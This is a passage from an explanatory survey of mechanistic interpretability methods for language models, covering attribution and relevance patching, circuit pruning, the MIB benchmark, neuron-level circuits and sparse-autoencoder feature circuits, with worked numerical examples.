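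The method with both corrections is called AtP*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement for queries and keys.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through a network and divides each layer's output among its inputs according to fixed rules. The rules treat the size of the vector in a normalisation step and the attention weights in an attention head as constants.

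The normalisation rule doesn't improve the estimate for every patch. In the two-dimensional example above, it holds the length at 5. The estimate for the whole vector is then 6 / 5 = 1.20, which is exactly right because the clean and corrupted vectors have the same length. For the single head, the estimate is 0.12, which is further from the real 0.086 than the gradient estimate of 0.077, because that patch changes the length.

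In tests on the name task, RelP improved the estimates greatly for MLP outputs and the residual stream but less for attention outputs, as this example would suggest. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the effects of real patching, using 100 prompt pairs and eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with gradients and 0.956 with RelP.

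RelP takes no more compute than attribution patching, but it requires choosing suitable rules for each type of layer. It also depends on a single run, and a ReLU that is off in that run gets a coefficient of 0. RelP would therefore miss the threshold in the earlier example, just as the plain gradient does.

### Using the estimates to choose what to patch

Researchers can check these estimates by actually patching the units. Kramár and colleagues do this in order of estimated effect, starting with the largest. At ten runs a second, checking the first 1,000 units takes less than two minutes per prompt pair. Overestimates do little harm because patching exposes them. The bigger problem is that the researcher may never test an important unit whose estimate is near zero.

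The comparison measured the total number of runs each method needed to find the units with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including a coarse-to-fine method that patched large blocks of units and then searched inside the blocks with the strongest effects. This is some evidence that a good estimate of small units' effects can be more efficient than working down to them from larger blocks. But the comparison covered only neurons and the inputs and outputs of heads, mostly on single prompt pairs, and left out whole layers and residual-stream vectors.

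Kramár and colleagues also propose a check for missed units. They set aside the top-ranked units, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the subsets that contain a given unit with those that don't. From this they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any unit they have missed. The limit covers only the effect of patching a unit alone, so the list could still omit a head with a strong backup.

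### Removing connections and learning masks

Before gradient estimates became common, the best-known automated search was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, describe it as a greedy search. It starts with all the connections between heads and MLP blocks and tries removing them. If performance stays within a set tolerance, it makes the removal permanent and continues on the smaller graph. The remaining connections form the circuit.

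ACDC uses real interventions, so it avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but it needs at least one run for every connection it tests. The result can also depend on the order in which it tests them. For example, if an OR gate has two inputs, the search removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

Learned masks avoid fixing an order. Each unit or connection gets a number m between 0 and 1, and passes on

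m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to preserve the behaviour while closing as many as possible. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for connections between components. Because many masks are partly or fully closed at the same time, the training measures how units matter in combination. The drawbacks are the compute that training takes and the need to choose how heavily to penalise open masks.

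### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

Haider and colleagues extend learned masks to several granularities at once. In GPT-2 small they put masks on attention blocks, MLP blocks, individual heads, the coordinates of attention outputs, the MLP neurons, and the coordinates of each MLP block's output. That comes to about 55,000 masks, and a single training run adjusts all of them to minimise

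loss = (1 − λ)(KL divergence from the full model + task loss) + λ(expected number of open masks)

The task loss is positive until the right answer leads the wrong one by a chosen margin, and λ controls the trade-off between performance and size. After training, a cut-off sets each mask to open or closed. Closing the mask on a block removes everything inside it, even components whose own masks are open. For example, closing one MLP block in GPT-2 small removes all 3,072 of its neurons.

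The table gives results for the name task in GPT-2 small. DiscoGP is a method that removes both connections and individual weights.

| Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP neurons removed | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | −0.18 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 6.687 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
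| Multi-granular pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 5.01 | 95.8% |

Multi-granular pruning keeps by far the fewest units and has the highest accuracy, but its KL divergence is nearly three times that of Edge Pruning. Its circuit predicts the right name as often as Edge Pruning's does, but its full set of predictions is further from the model's. Its divergence was also higher on a task about gendered pronouns, at 0.337 compared with 0.070 for Edge Pruning. On a task about comparing years, the two methods' divergences were almost equal.

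The sizes aren't directly comparable either. Edge Pruning removes connections, and Haider and colleagues count a unit as removed only if it has lost all its connections, so an MLP block that keeps one connection out of a hundred counts as fully retained. DiscoGP replaces what it removes with zeros rather than activations from a corrupted prompt, which makes its figures harder to compare with the rest.

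The smaller circuit's missing heads are another reason to doubt that it describes how GPT-2 normally does the task. It contains no attention in layers 1, 6, 8 and 11, where Wang and colleagues found six of their 26 heads, including two of the four S-inhibition heads. Another of the six is the negative head 11.10, whose absence may help to explain why the smaller circuit's logit difference is higher than Edge Pruning's. The two studies used different prompts, so the circuits needn't match. Still, the training optimised for any small set of units that could do the task, which may not be the set the full model relies on.

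Haider and colleagues trained their masks in about six minutes, while Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and used about five times as much memory. On Llama 3.2 1B, five training runs with different random starting values kept nearly the same heads. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the masks don't show which of the remaining units exchange information. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), working out what the selected parts do still largely requires human analysis. *S^3martCirc* (2026) tries to automate some of this analysis by searching over heads and neurons with a numerical measure of each unit's role as well as its importance.

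### Parts that cancel or replace each other

Suppose one group of neurons in an MLP block adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3. Patching the whole block then has no effect. A strict top-down search therefore discards the block and never tests its neurons, even though each group has a larger effect than many units the search keeps.

When masks at both levels are trained together, training can leave the block open, keep its helpful neurons and mask the others. Whether this happens depends on the loss. If the loss rewards only matching the full model and using few units, removing the whole block is still the best solution, because the output stays the same and the circuit gets smaller. A task loss that rewards a larger lead for the right answer favours keeping the helpful neurons. Joint search can therefore find parts that cancel, but a researcher who wants to know about both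 groups of neurons still has to patch them separately.

Cancellation between prompts is easier to handle, because a loss that compares the circuit with the model on each prompt captures effects that would cancel out in an average. Kramár and colleagues also prevent this cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging over prompts.

Backup heads cause a similar problem for any search that patches heads one at a time. JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), searches for sets of heads instead. It gives every head a score, samples sets that favour high-scoring heads, patches all the heads in each set together, and raises the scores of heads whose presence increases the effect. The sets start large and shrink during training, so the search first detects joint effects and then isolates the heads responsible. It can also hold some later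 heads at their normal values to stop them compensating, much as path patching does.

For the name task in GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a larger effect (0.74) than the main name movers (0.14). Averaging over sets and holding later heads fixed reversed the order, giving 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the main name movers.

Across 15 combinations of model and task, however, the advantage was slight. On a faithfulness score that gives more weight to small circuits, JuntaLearner averaged 0.59 with one fixed configuration per model. Ranking heads by the signed effect of patching each one separately also scored 0.59. Holding later heads fixed lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. JuntaLearner's practical advantage was its speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task and patching every head took 97.

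### The MIB benchmark

Researchers had tested most of these methods on different tasks with different measures. *CircuitKIT* warns that merely changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the prompts, the corrupted versions and the scoring. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits. (The other tests methods for finding the variables a model represents.)

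The circuit track covers the name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A method has to rank the model's connections or components, and the benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. For each circuit it replaces everything outside with activations from the corrupted prompt and calculates

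faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the logit difference. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. Two measures summarise the scores over all sizes. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task strongly, whereas CMD rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its weaknesses.

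In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on the benchmark, and three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The table compares some of the original methods with three of these entries on the name task.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 | CPR, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
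| EAP-IG, mixing embeddings | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Shared task: combined methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Shared task: connections with stable signs | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Shared task: whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Random rankings have a CMD of about 0.7. Among the original methods, the version of EAP-IG that needs less compute performed best on average. Whole components score low partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

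Surprisingly, actually patching each connection did much worse than EAP-IG on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also tested both methods on a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit, measuring how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. EAP-IG with mixed activations scored 0.81 and real patching scored 0.28, where chance is 0.5. The researchers suggest that real patching may have done worse partly because it runs slowly, which forced them to use fewer examples. They add that effects measured one connection at a time can mispredict what happens when many are removed together. An estimate that closely matches real patching therefore may not produce a good circuit.

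The combined entry averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's scores. The entry with stable signs recalculates the scores on resampled data and drops connections that help in some samples and hurt in others. The third entry scores complete paths from input to output, which worked well in GPT-2 but not in Qwen. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* calls combining methods a promising direction, though the team behind the combined entry submitted results for only three of the model and task combinations.

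*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which mainly studies neuron circuits, reports that RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two when compared with the original methods on Llama 3.1.

### What a high score rewards

EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 and CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 can't come from the same set of circuits. A curve with an area of 1.85 is on average 0.85 above 1, so its CMD must be at least 0.85. Presumably one set consists mainly of connections that help the right answer, and the other includes those with a large effect in either direction. Leaving out negative heads can raise CPR, because the circuit then gives the right answer a bigger lead than the full model does.

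The newest leaderboard result comes from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which reported first place in September 2026 with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The method learns a single ranking of units meant to work at every circuit size. Each training step picks a random size k, softly keeps the k highest-ranked units, mixes corrupted activations into the rest, and adjusts the ranking to improve the output. The paper shows that the first step gives the same result as a gradient estimate, and that one step averaged over sizes gives a form of integrated gradients. Learned masks and attribution estimates are therefore closely related, but training continues to improve the masks after the first step.

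But an average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6 for the same circuits. These circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer several times over. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. They also report an accuracy-based measure that gives equal weight to each proportional increase in circuit size.

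Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with circuits that Arora and colleagues released, using whole components and the public test data. Their totals over 12 model-task combinations work out to an average CMD of 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for the released circuits, worse than the random rankings of connections in the original benchmark. When they capped faithfulness at 1 and gave more weight to small circuits, the released circuits did better than JuntaLearner. The leading method is a strong choice for a researcher who wants a small set of units that can perform the task. But someone trying to explain the model's own behaviour, including the parts that work against the right answer, has more reason to choose a method with a low CMD.

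## Refining to individual neurons

A search over heads and MLP blocks often ends with a few MLP blocks that matter, each containing thousands of neurons. To find out which neurons are responsible and what they contribute, researchers typically follow four steps:

1. Rank the neurons by patching each one, or by estimating its effect from gradients.
2. Keep the top neurons, replace the others with their averages, and check how much of the behaviour survives. Then ablate only the top neurons and check how much disappears.
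3. Find out which inputs activate each top neuron and what it writes to the residual stream.
4. Use that description to predict what an intervention on the neuron will do to particular prompts, and test the prediction.

For the third step, researchers can apply direct logit attribution to a single neuron. Apart from normalisation, the contribution of neuron n to the logit of token t is

contribution(n, t) = a(n) · (v(n) · u(t))

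where a(n) is the neuron's activation, v(n) is the vector it writes, and u(t) is the token's unembedding vector. Reading a vector through the unembedding matrix in this way is known as the logit lens.

Only the activation a(n) depends on the prompt. A neuron can therefore change how strongly it affects a fixed set of tokens, but it can't directly favour one set on one prompt and an unrelated set on another. In many current models a(n) can also be negative, which reverses the effect, so researchers need to inspect both signs. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B whose activation is most positive on the English word "it" and most negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

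### Hidden activations and block outputs

Some earlier studies treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as its neurons. This choice can greatly change how many units a researcher has to patch. For example, a hidden neuron with an activation of 2 that writes along (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the residual stream. Restoring that contribution requires patching either one hidden activation or four output coordinates.

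Researchers say that the hidden activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity makes their individual coordinates natural units. The down-projection then mixes the neurons, so the block's output has no such basis.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measures the difference on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair of prompts has one plural and one singular subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars" (have) and "The secretary near the cars" (has). For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to rank the units and another 40 to test the circuits. They measured faithfulness with the units outside the circuit ablated, and completeness with the circuit itself ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

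When units were ranked by integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output coordinates. A few hidden neurons had much larger scores than the rest, so a short list captured more of the total effect. Circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than those of hidden neurons, but ranking units with RelP instead closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in the two Gemma 2 models tested.

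This weakens one argument for learned features. If a study compares them with output coordinates, some of their apparent advantage comes from the choice of baseline.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position, and in one circuit the same layer-19 neuron appears at three positions. The ablations apply only to MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running and the circuit doesn't explain what they do. A short list of neurons also isn't necessarily a simple mechanism. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they still needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness.

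### The greater-than neurons

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. Performance was measured as the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones. The model averaged 81.7 per cent on this measure over 10,000 prompts. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ended in 01, so a component patched from them would favour nearly every year.

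Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit in which seven heads bring the start year to the last position and MLP blocks 8 to 11 use it to favour later years. The score was still 72.7 per cent when everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompts, but fell to −36.6 per cent when only the circuit received them. They chose block 10 for closer study because it mainly affects the logits directly. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 56 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for its route through block 11.

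They then patched the direct contribution of each of the block's 3,072 neurons. Most had almost no effect. None of the strongest could compute greater-than alone, because a neuron promotes a fixed pattern of years, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. The fourth most important neuron favoured later years whatever the start year was. But the combined contributions of the top ten neurons formed a rough version of greater-than, and those of the top 100 or 200 formed a sharper one.

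In an invented model with only four years, neuron k (for k = 1, 2 or 3) switches on when the start year is at least k and lowers the logit of year k by 1.

| Start year | Logit of year 1 | Logit of year 2 | Logit of year 3 | Logit of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each neuron affects only one column, yet every row favours exactly the years after the start year. The real neurons are much less tidy.

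The logit lens ignores normalisation, so Hanna and colleagues checked its results by patching the top ten neurons together, and they saw the same pattern. They were less successful at explaining how the neurons read the start year. The vectors entering the MLP blocks were ordered by year along two directions, but removing those directions hardly affected performance. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small wrongly favours later years, and they found by path patching that the same circuit helps to explain this mistake.

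### Arithmetic neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used their descriptions of neurons to predict which prompts a model would do worse on after an ablation. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which every number is a single token. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and 100 to test it. The model answered all of these prompts correctly.

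Nikankin and colleagues used patching to trace arithmetic to a few heads, the first MLP block, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the model. Probes could read the answer from the last position only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers searched those layers for the neurons that write it. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, gave high faithfulness. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so a single list of "arithmetic" neurons would have mixed several circuits together.

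Their measure of faithfulness is fairly lenient. It starts from the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a circuit that gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one 20 scores 0.95, before the adjustment for a fully ablated model, even though it answers wrongly. The ablation tests described below are therefore important because they measure accuracy.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands. One neuron in layer 24 was strongly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. They call simple rules like this one heuristics. Neurons that depended on both operands tended to write likely answers directly, while neurons that depended on only one often wrote information for later layers. The researchers assigned a neuron to a heuristic when the prompts where it contributed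 most overlapped enough with the prompts that the heuristic covers. This classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

A few such rules can be enough to pick out one number. Suppose that, for "226 − 68 =", one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three boosts. If the third neuron is missing, 158 ties with 168 and 178, so the model has lost only some of the information.

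The researchers tested their account in two ways:

- **By heuristic.** They set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero and compared 100 prompts that the rule covers with 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and for most heuristics it fell by less on the others.
- **By prompt.** They used the operands and the answer to work out which heuristics should apply to a prompt, then ablated neurons from those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

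The second test is especially strong evidence, because the control neurons were also important for arithmetic and differed only in which prompts they should help with. The account explains the model's errors less well. Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, and those neurons contributed only slightly less in total to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, and that a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently.

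*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* adds some independent support. The study used 10,000 additions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to look for neurons whose effect depends on the last digit of the sum. For each of the ten digits, it found a neuron whose score could distinguish a random sum ending in that digit from a random one ending in a different digit at least 90 per cent of the time. The neurons' automatically generated descriptions didn't reveal this role and usually mentioned only general topics, such as numbers or dates.

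### Steering the neurons behind a state capital

The same study also examined the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had already studied it in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which learn features in place of neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP selected 257 neurons, after the researchers excluded 12 that were active on every dataset. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

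To test the groups, they multiplied the neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer, so its label remains a guess.

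The six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found, but this is less striking because the researchers knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. Multiplying an activation by −4 may also take the model well outside its normal range. A further experiment on a single "say a capital" neuron is more convincing. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset, and for most questions this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

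So one neuron can have a large and predictable effect on this task, but the study doesn't explain the other 234. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that they need better ways to group and describe them. This is harder because neuron circuits for different examples overlap little, as Li and Subramani reported.

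### Where refinement stalled: athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is an attempt to explain how early MLP layers retrieve a fact. The team prompted Pythia 2.8B with text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

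Nanda and colleagues succeeded at the coarse stages, finding that the first two attention layers bring the first name's embedding to the position of the last name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined names into a vector from which a linear probe can recover the athlete's sport, and later heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. Those five MLP layers alone, given the sum of the name embeddings as input, still reached 86 per cent accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

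They couldn't explain how the roughly 50,000 neurons in these five layers do this. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a full name and write the matching sport. Such a neuron would have to respond more to "Michael Jordan" than to either name in other combinations. If it did this by itself, its input would just be a sum of one part from each name, and the special response would appear only after the nonlinearity. But for the neurons that write the sport, the combination already had an effect on the input beyond this sum, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining.

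A second hypothesis was that the first few MLP layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, like a hash in computer science, and the later ones look up the sport for that code. If the codes were arbitrary, the probe could do no better than chance at predicting the sport of athletes it hadn't seen in training. But its accuracy on such athletes improved steadily through the layers that were supposed to produce the codes. This rules out a clean division between coding and lookup, although Nanda and colleagues think a weaker version of the idea may be partly true.

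They couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer, and gave up after about six or seven months of full-time work. They argue that memorising facts leaves little structure to find. Knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help with another's, whereas a neuron for even numbers is useful for thousands of sums. Nothing in training therefore favours meaningful intermediate steps for recalling facts, and many dense arrangements of weights will work equally well.

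This explanation is plausible, but the successful cases were also easier because the greater-than and arithmetic neurons are mostly in later layers and write directly to the logits, where researchers can read their output as tokens. The athlete neurons write to other neurons through several layers. Even in the greater-than study, how the neurons read their input remained unclear.

Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that someone could find more structure. They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors they produce and how later layers use them. They also take the failure as evidence against the ambition to reverse-engineer a whole model. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. Their approach is to build MLPs that store chosen facts, rather than to dissect trained ones.

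### Training models with sparse weights

Draye and colleagues made attention easier to trace by training it to use fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to every weight in the model. They train small transformers on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few places.

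They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything else was replaced with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance.

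The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Each edge is a single nonzero weight, and each node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

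A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Averaging dilutes the signal as the list gets longer. In a simplified case, two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, the same as one in five, so the circuit should close a longer nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model does fail on longer nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's small size.

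However, Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they explained in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense models, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, but describe the results as preliminary.

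Later work has examined individual weights. Like heads, they can play different roles in different tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations that pass its two checks, far more than in dense models.

The circuits themselves are more controversial. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports replicating the main results on simple English stories, but also gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method produces unfaithful circuits. This is possibly because the method, like the multi-granular pruning of GPT-2, rewards any small circuit that can do the task. The bracket circuit is partly protected from this objection because it predicted an error in the full model, but a circuit that has passed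 only the ablation tests is not.

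## Refining to sparse-autoencoder features and learned directions

Neuron circuits are hard to interpret, so researchers also split activations along directions learned from data. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, whereas distributed alignment search learns directions for one variable that the researcher specifies in advance.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

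An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature in its dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

It then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions, W_enc, b_enc and b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Minimising the squared distance makes the reconstruction more accurate, and minimising the sum of the strengths pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

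Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional vectors contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and λ is 1. The SAE could rebuild x = (3.2, 3.9) exactly by using the first two directions with strengths 3.2 and 3.9, which gives a loss of 7.1. Using only the third direction with a strength of 5 gives (3, 4), which is slightly wrong, but the loss is 5.05.

If a researcher passed only x̂ = (3, 4) to the rest of the model, later layers would receive a vector the model never computed. To avoid this, the researcher also keeps the error, e = x − x̂, which is (0.2, −0.1) here. Since x = x̂ + e, passing on the sum leaves the model's output unchanged. The researcher can then change one feature while holding e fixed. For example, lowering the third feature's strength from 5 to 2 gives (1.2, 1.6) + (0.2, −0.1) = (1.4, 1.5).

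The error e contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and it has no label. If patching e has a large effect on the answer, the features are missing part of the mechanism, however sensible their labels look. Even a small error can have a large effect if later layers are especially sensitive to the directions it lies in. The effect of e therefore belongs in the results alongside the effects of the features.

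### From features to a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a procedure for finding circuits of SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, and the errors make up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. The procedure has six steps:

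1. Treat every feature and every error term, at each token position, as a node.
2. Estimate the effect of patching each node. Marks and colleagues averaged gradients over ten steps, because a single gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.
3. Keep the nodes whose absolute effect is above a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections from gradients too, much as edge attribution patching does, and apply a second threshold.
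5. Label the remaining features by looking at the text that activates them and the tokens they promote.
6. Test the circuit's faithfulness and completeness, using average values for whatever is ablated.

They tested the procedure on subject–verb agreement, using the same four sentence types as the Llama neuron study described earlier. Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits accounted for most of the model's performance on new sentences, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Ablating a few of these nodes eliminated the performance, even with every error term left in place, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

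The gap between features and neurons is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, and the later study found that circuits of hidden MLP neurons can match SAE circuits. An error node is also a whole vector, so it can carry much more information than a single neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing only those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

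Getting a circuit small enough to label required a higher threshold, which left 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be singular, as in "does". Some of the features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to the end of it. This is a readable account of how the model makes the verb agree with "athlete" rather than "managers", but the 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four-fifths of the performance depends on nodes that the account leaves out.

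Marks and colleagues also ran the procedure on thousands of behaviours that they found automatically by clustering similar predictions. One cluster contained sequences such as "A3 … A", which the model continues with "4". The model produced this apparently single behaviour by combining general features for the next item in a series with narrow features that recognise particular patterns and copy the "3".

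### Removing an unintended signal from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used a method called SHIFT to test whether people can act on feature labels. In SHIFT, a person reads the features in a classifier's circuit and removes those that seem irrelevant to its task. The researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to recognise a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender.

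The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, for example because they promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero. The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The ideal accuracy for gender is 50 per cent, which is chance. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy for profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
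|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did nearly as well as training on the balanced data, without using any examples of female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues found essentially none of the neurons interpretable, so they abandoned a version in which people judged neurons. Choosing neurons automatically did much worse than SHIFT, even though it used the balanced data.

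This is good evidence that the labels were accurate enough to be useful, and the test doesn't require a complete circuit. But the researchers had chosen the dataset knowing that gender was the unintended signal, and gender is easy to recognise in text. A human reader might miss a less familiar signal.

### A position signal in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John" mainly by using the position of the repeated name, but didn't work out how the model represents that position. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024) investigates this with SAEs trained on the attention outputs of every layer.

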